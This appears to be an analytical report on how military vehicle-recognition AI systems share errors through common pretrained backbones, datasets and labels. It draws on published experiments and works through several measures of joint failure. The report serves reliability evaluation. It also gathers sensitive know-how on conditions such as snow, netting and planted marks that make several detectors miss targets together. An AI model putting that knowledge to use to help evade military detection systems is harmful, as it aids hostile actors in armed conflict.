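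The causes were often ordinary mistakes. Some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding caused wrong answers in borderline cases. All 27 programs also shared one small component, a comparison function that the researchers required, which limited precision further. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model.

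A dispute followed with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process casual. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

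In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also said that counting identical faults missed the point, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the six-program study had tested independence. A NASA group that included Kelly later ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and, according to the reply, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. The two were defending their own work, but their point about identical faults seems right, and the NASA result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a casual process fully explained their results.

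The critics had a stronger case against broader readings of the experiment, which covered one small problem and used mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs. Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that independence could not be assumed. They found clear evidence that separate versions bring some gain in reliability, but no agreement on how much. Neural networks acquire their faults in training rather than from programmers' mistakes, so the size of the effect in 1986 does not carry over to target recognition. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that systems developed separately will fail separately.

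### Different mistakes on the same image

One of Joseph's objections was that Knight and Leveson counted any coincident failure, even though a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors. The distinction also matters for vehicle classifiers, because an officer who compares two wrong labels is alerted to a problem only if the labels differ. κ does not reflect this difference, because it depends only on whether each answer was right.

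Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that separates them, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). They developed it for language models answering multiple-choice questions, but it can also compare image classifiers. It uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer:

observed agreement = average over inputs of the sum, over all answers, of (model 1's probability × model 2's probability)

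expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and n is the number of possible answers, if it is the same for every input. The division by n − 1 reflects the assumption that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. With two possible answers there is only one way to be wrong, so CAPA reduces to κ if each model picks a single answer instead of assigning probabilities.

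Suppose two classifiers choose among five vehicle types on 1,000 images. Each is wrong on 100 images, both are wrong on 50, and each gives its chosen label a probability of 1. Expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/4, or 0.8125. If they give the same wrong label on all 50 images, observed agreement is 0.90 and CAPA is about 0.47. If their wrong labels differ on all 50, observed agreement is 0.85 and CAPA is 0.20. In both cases, κ is 0.44.

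CAPA stays above zero in the second case even though the classifiers never make the same mistake, because they are still right on the same images more often than chance. CAPA measures overall similarity, so a force that wants to know how often two systems would falsely confirm each other should also count how often they give the same wrong label. The assumption that mistakes are spread evenly is also doubtful for vehicles. Almost any classifier is more likely to confuse a T-72 with another tank than with a bus, and the multiple-choice form of CAPA would count some of that shared confusion as similarity between the models.

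Using probabilities has a clearer benefit. Two models that give "tank" 49% and 51% are nearly identical, but a 50% cut-off makes them look as if they disagree. However, a detector's confidence score is not always a true probability, so two forces would need to check that a score of 0.41 means about the same thing in both systems before using the scores in CAPA.

### Choosing a measure for each kind of error

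The most useful figure for missed targets is the joint failure rate, read together with each system's own miss rate. Analysts can then use κ to compare pairs of detectors. CAPA would add little, since a detector can miss a tank in only one way. The count should include only targets that were present. If the 1,000 tank images came with 9,000 empty fields that both detectors handled correctly, each error rate would fall from 10% to 1% and H would rise from 5 to 50, though each detector would still miss the same tanks as before.

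False alarms are harder to measure because a detector can put a box almost anywhere in a frame, so there is no natural count of the times it could have raised a false alarm and didn't. Both H and κ need that count. An analyst could divide a flight into ten-second intervals and score each one, but the result would depend on the interval's length. Matching false alarms by place and time is simpler. If two detectors each raise 30 on the same flight and 12 of them match, the overlap is 40%. This figure still depends on how close two boxes must be to count as a match, so the forces should agree on the rule before the test.

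A measure of shared misclassification should record which label each system assigned. For vehicles that both systems detected, the comparison should report how often they gave the same wrong label, with CAPA as a summary for comparing many pairs of systems. It should also list the mistakes that matter most, since it is much more dangerous for two systems to both mistake a minivan for an armoured personnel carrier than for both to mistake a T-72 for a T-80.

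### What two forces would need to exchange

Both systems have to process exactly the same images, which Geirhos and colleagues treat as a precondition for κ. The images have to be hard enough to produce errors, because two systems with perfect scores can't be compared. Neither developer should have trained on them.

For each image, the forces would need an agreed record of what was really there and each system's boxes, labels and confidence scores, along with the model version and threshold. They would not need to exchange weights or training data. They should keep detections below the threshold, so that an analyst could see whether a joint miss would disappear at a lower threshold. With notes on range, weather and camouflage, the analyst could also sort by difficulty as described above.

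A list of scenes that defeat both detectors would be very useful to an enemy. To keep that list secret, a laboratory that both forces trust could hold the images, run both systems and release only the totals.

Forces that refused to share results for each image could still compare confusion matrices, tables that show how often a system mistakes one class for another. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) used such tables to measure how much two systems' patterns of mistakes differed across the 240 possible kinds of confusion among 16 categories. This difference did not correlate with κ. Forces comparing the tables could therefore learn that two systems both tend to mistake lorries for tanks, but not whether they mistake the same lorries.

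The test set would also have to be large. Two independent detectors, each with a 1% error rate, would jointly miss about one tank in 10,000, so a set of 1,000 tanks would probably contain no joint misses and show very little. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and the same arithmetic applies to joint misses.

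κ also needs a margin of error, which published studies have often left out, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. The paper recommends bootstrapping, in which an analyst repeatedly draws a new sample from the test results, recalculates κ each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. With drone footage the analyst should draw whole flights rather than single frames, because a hundred consecutive frames of one hidden tank are closer to one test than to a hundred.

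## What a shared pretrained model does to errors

Two armies that fine-tune the same backbone start with the same features, including any faults in them. How many of those faults both detectors keep depends on how much of the network each army retrains and on which images. If both leave the backbone unchanged, their errors are likely to be very similar. If both retrain all of it, the shared starting point has a smaller and less predictable effect, at least on the civilian images researchers have tested.

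### What a detector inherits

Inheritance is easiest to see in linear probing, because the backbone doesn't change. If f(x) is its list of features for an image x, the final classifier combines them using weights w:

score = w · f(x) + b

Training can change only w and the offset b. If the backbone gives nearly the same features to a tank under a net and to a bush, the classifier will give them nearly the same score, whatever images the army trains on. A second army that trains a probe on the same backbone will have the same problem, even if it uses entirely different images.

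Pretraining determines which differences between images a backbone ignores. Many methods that use no human labels train the network to give similar features to altered copies of one photograph, such as recoloured ones. This helps the network recognise a car in any colour, but it might also make the network less sensitive to the slight colour difference between a camouflage net and the leaves around it. Sometimes the features still contain the difference, but in a form that a linear classifier can't use. That may be one reason probing did so much worse than full fine-tuning in Inkawhich's radar tests.

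Associations from pretraining can also survive fine-tuning. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a linear classifier to explain why in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* Each fine-tuning step changes the weights by a multiple of the training example, so a feature that is zero in every fine-tuning example keeps its weight from pretraining.

Suppose a classifier has three features (tracks, turret and snow) and reports a tank when the score is above zero. Its pretrained weights are 1, 1 and −4, because few tanks in the pretraining photographs stood in snow. Two armies fine-tune it on different summer images. The first gets weights of 1.5, 1.5 and −4, and the second gets 1, 2.5 and −4. In summer a tank scores 3 with the first army's classifier and 3.5 with the second's. In snow it scores −1 and −0.5, so both armies miss it.

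Real networks aren't linear, so Salman and colleagues also ran experiments. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, and pretrained a network on the result. They then adapted the network to other tasks using images without squares. After linear probing, pasting a square onto a test image caused more mistakes than it did in networks whose pretraining data had no squares. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. When they spread squares evenly across the classes in the new training data, full fine-tuning removed the association, while linear probing removed only part of it.

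An enemy could plant such a mark on purpose, but ordinary photographs also contain associations. In another experiment, the pretraining photographs showed dogs with people and cats without them. The researchers then trained the network further on photographs without people. Whether a person was in the picture still strongly affected the network's answers, after both probing and full fine-tuning.

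Standard ImageNet pretraining had similar effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, still reacted to yellow circles, which are associated with tennis balls in ImageNet, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. These experiments tested one network at a time, so they show that many detectors could inherit the same association but not how often two of them would fail together.

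Developers can often undo this inheritance. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with little loss of performance. This is consistent with the results of Salman and colleagues, who also removed the yellow-square association when fine-tuning could change every weight. But a developer has to know about an association and have images that contradict it. An army that has never filmed its targets in snow has no such images, and its allies may not have any either.

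The kind of pretraining may also matter. Ranjit and Ray (2023) found in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* that models pretrained on labelled images were more likely to keep their biases after finetuning than models pretrained without labels. They studied gender bias, so this only hints at how models that recognise vehicles might behave.

### The arithmetic of a shared backbone

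Chance in pretraining, from the random starting weights and the order of the images, can leave one backbone good at a certain scene and another bad at it. Suppose half of all possible backbones are good at telling a tank under camouflage netting from a bush, and a detector fine-tuned from one of them misses the tank 10% of the time. The other half are bad at it, and their detectors miss the tank 90% of the time.

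Two armies with separately pretrained backbones would then both miss the tank 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). With a shared backbone, they would both miss it 41% of the time, the average of 0.1² and 0.9². Four armies would all miss it about 6% of the time with separate backbones and 33% with a shared one. This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula, but the variance now comes from the backbone instead of the scene. Each army still misses the tank half the time on average, so sharing doesn't make any single detector worse. Sharing also makes both armies more likely to find the tank together.

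Repeating the fine-tuning would not help much if the backbone is bad. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, makes a related distinction between errors that come from an unrepresentative training sample and errors that come from random choices during training. It proves that, under certain conditions, several runs on one sample can greatly reduce joint failures caused by the random choices. Reducing joint failures caused by the sample generally requires more data. For an army that only fine-tunes, a bad backbone is like a bad sample because repeating the fine-tuning does not change it.

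### The test of the component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani and colleagues tested their hypothesis first on shared data and then on shared models. For shared data, they used a US census survey of 3.6 million people and trained three models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A joint failure meant that all three models were wrong about the same person. They also used 1,000 German credit contracts and the records of 21,790 American law students, with two predictions for each.

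In one condition, all the models trained on the same n records, while in the other, each model trained on its own n records, drawn at random from the same source. Each model therefore had the same amount of data in both conditions, and the expected rate of joint failure was almost the same. The researchers tried four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials.

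Models trained on identical records generally had a higher H (joint failures relative to chance). There were exceptions, such as logistic regression on the census data, where H was sometimes as high or higher when the models had separate records. Joint failures are rare, so a few people can change H considerably. On the census data, the effect of sharing records was clearest when the samples were small, probably because two large samples from one source are very similar anyway.

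The vision experiment used CLIP, a public model pretrained on images and captions from the web. The researchers built one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They did this in three ways: linear probing, fine-tuning all of CLIP, and training a network with the same architecture from scratch. They repeated each method with five random seeds.

They expected H to be highest for probing, because both models then keep all of CLIP's weights. Fine-tuning would come next, since the models share only their starting weights, and training from scratch would come last. Instead, the models trained from scratch had the highest H, followed by probing and then fine-tuning.

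Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a more complex form of data sharing explains the result. The models trained from scratch had learned only from the celebrity photographs, so they picked up the quirks of that collection. CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied set, which may have kept the models built on it from picking up the same quirks. The experiment was not designed to test this conjecture.

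The models trained from scratch were a poor example of systems that share nothing, because they shared an architecture and were trained on the same collection. The comparison between probing and fine-tuning is cleaner, since both began with CLIP, and it supports the hypothesis. Fine-tuning usually makes models more accurate, which raises H if κ stays the same, so H may understate the fall in κ.

The language experiment adapted one model, RoBERTa, to four text-classification tasks. H was again highest for probing. BitFit, a light method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged, gave about the same H as full fine-tuning, so the share of weights that models have in common is a poor guide to how many errors they share. But because the four tasks used different texts, the researchers could not count joint failures on the same text and could only compare failure rates for groups, such as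 texts that mention women.

None of this transfers easily to targeting. A celebrity's hair might hide both an earring and a necklace, but detecting each is a different task, whereas two armies' detectors look for the same tank and could well have more errors in common. Each vision system also contained only two models. The researchers started with four tasks but dropped glasses and neckties because those models made so few errors that all four models never failed on the same face. The images were also clear portraits, without the distance or camouflage that makes a tank hard to find.

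### One backbone adapted in several ways

*Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the military case, because all its models did the same job on the same medical images. The job was to outline an object, such as a polyp in the bowel or the optic cup (a hollow at the back of the eye). The researchers trained four models, with different random seeds, on each of 11 public backbones, including versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. They scored every outline from 0 (no overlap with the correct one) to 1 (a perfect match).

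They then measured how closely two models' scores rose and fell together from image to image. A correlation of 1 means the scores moved in step, and 0 means no linear relationship. The table gives average correlations for two of the tasks, with the two sizes of DINOv2 counted as one backbone.

| Task | Adaptation | Same backbone | Different backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic cup | Frozen backbone, linear output layer | 0.87 | 0.31 |
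| Optic cup | Frozen backbone, larger added network | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Optic cup | Full fine-tuning, small weight changes | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Optic cup | Full fine-tuning, larger weight changes | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Polyps | Frozen backbone, linear output layer | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Polyps | Frozen backbone, larger added network | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Polyps | Full fine-tuning, small weight changes | 0.89 | 0.65 |
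| Polyps | Full fine-tuning, larger weight changes | 0.80 | 0.62 |

With frozen backbones and linear output layers, sharing a backbone made a large difference on all five main tasks. Images that are hard for every model do not seem to explain this, because the difference grew after adjusting for how well other families of backbone had done on each image.

Full fine-tuning reduced that difference on both tasks, but in different ways. For polyps, larger weight changes made models with the same backbone less alike. For the optic cup, models with the same backbone stayed as similar as before, while models with different backbones became much more alike. An army that fully fine-tuned its model to make its errors less like its ally's would have partly succeeded in the first case but not in the second.

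Choi and colleagues also calculated an effective pool size, which estimates how many independent models a group of M models is worth:

effective size = M / (1 + (M − 1) × average correlation between failures)

An outline counted as a failure if its score was in the worst third of all scores. For the optic cup, four models with different frozen backbones were equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones, but to only 1.6 or 1.7 after full fine-tuning. For polyps, the figure stayed near 1.6. These results need careful interpretation because fine-tuning also raised the scores. The worst third of the optic cup outlines scored below 0.52 with frozen backbones and below about 0.77 after fine-tuning, so many of the later failures were much milder.

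Different backbones may have become more similar because all the models for a task trained on the same medical images, and full fine-tuning gave those images more influence over the result. Two armies would often have the same backbone but different training images. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists this as a separate way for errors to become correlated. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Bommasani and colleagues in their vision experiment measured this case, which is probably the most important gap in the evidence on shared backbones.

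Architecture could also explain some of the similarity. When Choi and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the optic cup images, two networks with the same architecture had a correlation of 0.84, close to the 0.87 for fine-tuned models with the same backbone. With frozen backbones, however, pretraining mattered far more than architecture. Five backbones of broadly the same design but with different pretraining had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.36.

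Armies might also use related backbones instead of identical ones, such as a small and a large DINOv2. In a wider comparison of 17 frozen backbones, pairs from the same family had average correlations of 0.40 to 0.75, depending on the task. Pairs from different families had 0.19 to 0.65, and models with the same backbone had at least 0.96. Related backbones were only somewhat more alike than unrelated ones.

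A specialised backbone may also be built from a public model. The medical backbone RAD-DINO started as a copy of DINOv2 and was then trained on chest X-rays. It resembled DINOv2 more than any of the other main backbones on the optic cup task, but not on polyps or on a third task. A military laboratory that continued pretraining a public model could likewise end up with a backbone that behaves quite differently from the original, but only testing would show whether it did.

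There is less evidence on light fine-tuning of image models. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) examines versions of CLIP that kept only some of the changes made by fine-tuning. One kept changes to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image, and another kept changes to the MLP layers, which process each part separately. These two versions gave the same answer on 68% to 93% of images, depending on the dataset.

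The overlap in the errors they fixed varied more. Both versions corrected 81% of the original model's errors on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but only 25% on a set of aircraft images. Two armies that retrained different parts of one backbone might therefore fix many of the same errors and leave many of the same ones unfixed. The overlap between armies could be lower, though, because both sets of changes tested here came from a single training run on the same data. Some errors may also have been easy for any method to fix.

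### The STORE dataset and the European benchmark

For military vehicles, the best public evidence is the benchmark by Liezenga and colleagues, which used images from STORE, a European Defence Fund project to build a shared database for target recognition. The test set has 80 videos, with labels for 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. Most of the military vehicles are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank, the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle and the 2S3 self-propelled howitzer.

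The researchers tested six versions of YOLO and two detectors based on DETR, a newer design that uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They ran each detector as released and again after fine-tuning on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. VisDrone has no tanks, so they merged cars, lorries and tanks into one "vehicle" class. The results therefore can't show whether a detector would confuse a civilian minivan with an armoured vehicle.

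The table gives average precision in per cent, before and after fine-tuning, for one size of each detector. The columns for small and large objects use a stricter version of the measure, so their scores cannot be compared with those for viewpoint.

| Detector | Seen from the air | Seen from the ground | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 15.4 → 18.5 | 22.6 → 13.1 | 3.2 → 4.9 | 58.9 → 24.0 |
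| YOLOv8 | 13.6 → 16.5 | 25.3 → 14.7 | 6.4 → 6.5 | 52.9 → 22.3 |
| YOLOv9 | 13.6 → 19.1 | 23.1 → 14.3 | 6.2 → 6.7 | 50.4 → 22.6 |
| YOLOv10 | 13.5 → 18.8 | 22.3 → 12.9 | 5.8 → 6.7 | 50.9 → 23.0 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 → 18.8 | 26.7 → 10.6 | 7.4 → 6.1 | 53.4 → 16.1 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 → 19.2 | 28.3 → 14.6 | 7.9 → 6.7 | 55.2 → 33.0 |
| RT-DETR | 18.7 → 25.8 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 7.7 → 8.1 | 54.9 → 39.7 |
| D-FINE | 16.9 → 23.4 | 26.2 → 19.9 | 6.6 → 6.6 | 50.9 → 36.1 |

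Fine-tuning on the same civilian images raised every detector's scores on aerial views and lowered them on ground views. Scores for large objects also fell for every detector, but least for the two DETR detectors, so design affected the size of the change. All the aerial footage came from a French site with a mild climate and all the ground footage from a snowy site in Norway, so some of the difference between the aerial and ground results may be due to weather or location.

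The study reports only accuracy, not how often the detectors miss the same targets, but with such low scores they must share many misses. If two detectors each missed 80% of small vehicles, both would miss at least 60% of them. The shared misses would be 64% if their errors were unrelated and 80% if they were identical. Sharing a backbone can't add much to joint misses when both detectors already miss most targets. Sharing one could matter far more after training on military images, which Liezenga and colleagues consider essential for a capable system.

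The STORE partners could probably measure the overlap without recording new footage, by comparing the detectors' results for each vehicle. YOLOv8 and D-FINE both learned from MS COCO but have different designs. YOLO-World uses YOLOv8's design to extract image features but learned from other datasets. Comparing κ for these pairs would give a first idea of whether pretraining data or design matters more. Each detector also has the same starting weights as its fine-tuned version. If the two missed the same tanks much more often than two unrelated detectors of similar accuracy, that would be direct evidence that errors on military vehicles can survive fine-tuning.

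## What shared training data and labels do to errors

Two detectors with unrelated backbones can still make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on the same images. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* treats suppliers using different architectures but the same dataset as a separate scenario, and considers correlated errors likely. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) suggests that this is because networks with largely overlapping training sets adjust to the same patterns, so they should produce similar features for the same image. Tests by Bommasani and colleagues fit this explanation, since models with identical training records generally had a higher H.

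Those tests used tabular data and did not examine what caused the shared mistakes. A shared collection of battlefield images could cause such mistakes if it leaves out an object or a condition, if its labels merge or misname vehicles, or if it shows each kind of vehicle against a background that identifies it. Test images from the same collection can hide all of these problems.

### Objects and conditions missing from the collection

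A gap in shared training data makes a joint error more likely, but not certain. Two detectors trained only on the same summer footage were trained on no images of tanks in snow, so both might miss one. Both might also find it, since a turret looks much the same in any season.

In radar experiments, accuracy can fall quickly outside the training conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* varied the depression angle, which is how far below horizontal the radar points, while keeping the number of training images fixed. When the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, the networks named 57% of vehicles correctly on average. This fell to 39% at a gap of 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help, because it left fewer images at the angle that mattered most.

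A gap in training data that affects only some vehicle types can cause more errors on those types than a gap that affects every type. In another experiment, the networks trained on 40 vehicle types at 15° but on only 30 of those types at 60°. At 60°, they correctly identified the other ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. They misidentified 89.5% of the 60° images of those ten types as one of the other 30. Apparently they had learned to associate the look of a 60° image with the 30 types they had trained on at that angle.

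The drop appeared with every random seed and with different vehicles left out, so several firms using the same incomplete library would probably all have trouble with the same vehicles. Their systems might give those vehicles different wrong names, but the study did not compare this. Operators would get little warning, because the networks were right about 69% of the time on the better-covered types. The study suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever its angle is far from that of the nearest library image of a candidate vehicle. This is practical for angles because the radar operator already knows them, but there is no comparable number for a new paint scheme.

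### Labels that merge or misname vehicles

If annotators give tanks and minivans the same label, no detector trained only on those labels can learn to tell them apart.

Liezenga and colleagues used two definitions of a vehicle for the European benchmark. For the detectors as released, they counted bicycles, boats and aeroplanes as well as cars and lorries. For fine-tuning, they counted only cars, vans, trucks and buses, and left out motorcycle labels. A fine-tuned detector that missed a soldier on a motorcycle would therefore have been consistent with its labels. This did no harm in a benchmark, but if several firms trained products on the same labels, those products would all have the same blind spot.

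Wrong labels are most likely to cause shared errors when they follow a rule. Suppose a collection has 1,000 images of civilian vans with roof aerials, and tired annotators label 200 of them, at random, as military command vehicles. A classifier that picks the most likely label will still call such a van civilian. Now suppose the annotators follow instructions to label any van with an aerial as a command vehicle. All 1,000 images get the wrong label, and every competent classifier trained on them will repeat the mistake. Labeling more images under the same instructions would only reinforce it.

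Missing labels can have a similar effect. Detector training usually treats everything outside the annotators' boxes as background. If the annotators skip tanks under nets because they can't make them out, training on those labels pushes every detector towards ignoring such tanks.

These problems matter more when many programmes get their labels from one place, as under NGA's Sequoia contract. Individual annotators' mistakes would probably average out over a project of that size, but a mistake in the labelling instructions could end up in every model that used the labels.

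### How classifiers learned the grass in MSTAR

The best-documented case of a misleading background is MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, released in the 1990s. It has 14,557 images of vehicles on grassland. The ground also reflects the radar, producing unwanted echoes called clutter. According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), all the images of one vehicle type often have the same background. A classifier can therefore get the right answer by recognising the clutter rather than the vehicle.

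Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the clutter (the surrounding grass), so the network depended on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle. The results varied greatly between vehicles. The network recognised 70% of BTR-70 armoured personnel carriers from the clutter alone, but only 6% from the vehicle alone. It recognised 99% of ZSU-23-4 tracked anti-aircraft guns from the vehicle alone.

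Some of that drop may have come from the black patches themselves, since the network had never trained on images with parts missing. The background-only test in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* avoided this by masking the training images the same way as the test images. Accuracy in that test was about 75%, and it was still 73.3% when the network was given only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%. The grass was therefore unnecessary for high accuracy, but nothing in the training data prevented the network from using it.

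A single network's reliance on grass could be a quirk of its design. To test this, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, compared eight networks using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. The players here are the vehicle (V), its radar shadow (S) and the clutter (C). If v is the network's score for the correct class when only certain regions are visible, then

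credit for C = ⅓[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Each bracket is the amount that adding the clutter raises the score, and the fractions average these amounts over every order in which the regions could be added. The clutter's share of the credit was between 27% and 50%, depending on the network. In four of the eight networks, it was larger than the vehicle's share. The largest network had about 90 times as many adjustable weights as the smallest, and all eight scored between 93% and 98% on the standard test.

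This is good evidence that quite different networks can learn the same false cue from one dataset. However, Li and colleagues did not check whether the networks misclassified the same images, and the networks used the clutter in somewhat different ways. Part of the cue was the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which differed between vehicle types in a similar way in the training and test images. When the researchers randomised this ratio, the clutter's measured contribution fell, but the larger networks still relied on the clutter's texture.

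Developers can weaken the cue in several ways. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that a network trained on the vehicles alone recognized targets much better than one trained on whole images. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* proposes generating versions of each image with different clutter and training the network to produce the same features for all of them. Two firms' systems trained on MSTAR could therefore make different errors if only one firm took such a step.

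### Newer radar datasets and pretrained models

Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building a replacement for MSTAR. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of surroundings, including a factory, a city and woodland. The total of 194,324 images includes two versions of each image in different coordinates.

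The greater variety did not remove the false cue. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* found that a network could still identify 63.3% of the vehicles from the background alone, compared with 2.5% by guessing. The researchers then trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them in the other three settings. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Visible part of the image | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
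|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 94.7 | 30.8 |

Removing most of the background helped in new scenes, but the network was still wrong about more than two-thirds of the vehicles, so the background explains only part of the failure. The square around each vehicle still contained some ground, so a tighter crop might have helped more.

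Radar pretraining also came with greater dependence on background, which standard scores don't show. SARATR-X, the model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and a network pretrained on photographs both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicle removed from the images, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network 73.3%.

In Liu and colleagues' test on new scenes, SARATR-X was right 19.5% of the time and the photographic network 16.5%. Even if they were never right about the same image, both must have been wrong on at least 64% of the images. The networks had different designs and pretraining but the same training images. The test was also very hard, so without a similar pair trained on separate images, nobody can say how much of the overlap in errors came from sharing data.

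### Test sets from the same source

Developers could overlook the MSTAR problem because the standard test repeats the conditions of the training images. The training images were taken at a depression angle of 17° and the test images at 15°, both over similar grassland, so a network that recognises the grass passes the test. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR. Two developers can therefore each report 99% accuracy without giving a buyer two independent pieces of evidence.

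Dividing images at random can also put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The everyday test in ATRNet-STAR randomly assigns 70% of the images to the training set and the rest to the test set. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so many test images have a close copy in the training set. Drone footage has the same problem if frames from one flight end up in both sets. Dividing the footage by flight would remove the near-copies, but both sets would still show the same season and terrain. To test a model on a different season or terrain, a developer would have to hold back several months of footage or a whole region.

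Two forces measuring how often their systems fail together should therefore record their common test set in a place that neither system's training images came from, and have people outside the original labelling team label it. Such cooperation has some precedent. *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar* (Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues, 2008) describes a NATO group in which specialists from more than ten countries and organisations evaluated radar recognition algorithms.

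### Three firms and footage from one front

Suppose three firms train detectors on the same drone footage, recorded between May and September over flat farmland. Most civilians had left the area, so 95 of every 100 lorries in the footage are military. The firms sell their detectors to a force that guards a mountain border in winter. There, 95 of every 100 lorries are civilian, and many carry timber.

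A timber lorry with a dark green cab drives up to the border. Suppose that this appearance is three times as common among civilian lorries as among military ones. A detector that has learned how common each kind of lorry was in the footage would in effect calculate the odds that this one is military as

95/5 × 1/3 ≈ 6.3 to 1

or a probability of about 86%. With the proportions at the border, the odds would be 5/95 × 1/3, which gives a probability of less than 2%. All three detectors would tend to make this mistake whatever their architecture, and fitting the footage more closely would not correct it.

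The three detectors would probably share some other errors. If the annotators labelled every pick-up truck as military because only soldiers drove them on that front, all three would report farmers' pick-ups as military vehicles. If parked vehicles in the footage nearly always stood beside trees, all three might also give low scores to vehicles on bare, snowy slopes. That effect would vary by firm, and would probably be smaller for a firm that had pasted vehicles onto varied backgrounds during training.

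Each firm's own decisions would prevent some errors and cause others. The first firm adds thousands of photographs of civilian lorries, so its detector labels the timber lorry correctly. The second shows only detections that score above 0.9, which hides the timber lorry but also any army lorry that scores 0.8. The third shrinks each frame to save computing power and misses distant vehicles that the other two find.

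Testing on more summer footage from the same front would probably expose the third firm's problem with distant vehicles. It would reveal almost nothing about the timber lorry or the pick-ups, because the test footage would have the same proportions and labels as the training data. The usual test is therefore better at finding errors that differ between firms than errors they share.

### Whether more combat data would outweigh the shared errors

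Sharing data could plausibly reduce joint failure, because the data each firm collected on its own would be much worse. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence argues in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that private companies could hardly build a dataset as large and as good as the one in Avengers Labs.

Whether sharing data increases joint failures depends on how much it lowers each system's miss rate, p, and how much it raises the correlation between their misses, κ. The probability that both systems miss is p² + κp(1 − p). Suppose two firms train systems on separate, small collections, each system misses 20% of tanks, and hard scenes alone give them a κ of 0.3. Both then miss the same tank 8.8% of the time. If a large shared collection cuts each system's miss rate to 10%, joint misses fall to 6.4% even if κ doubles to 0.6. At that miss rate, sharing would increase joint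 misses only if κ rose above about 0.87. But if shared data lowered the miss rate only to 18%, the same rise in κ to 0.6 would increase joint misses to about 12%.

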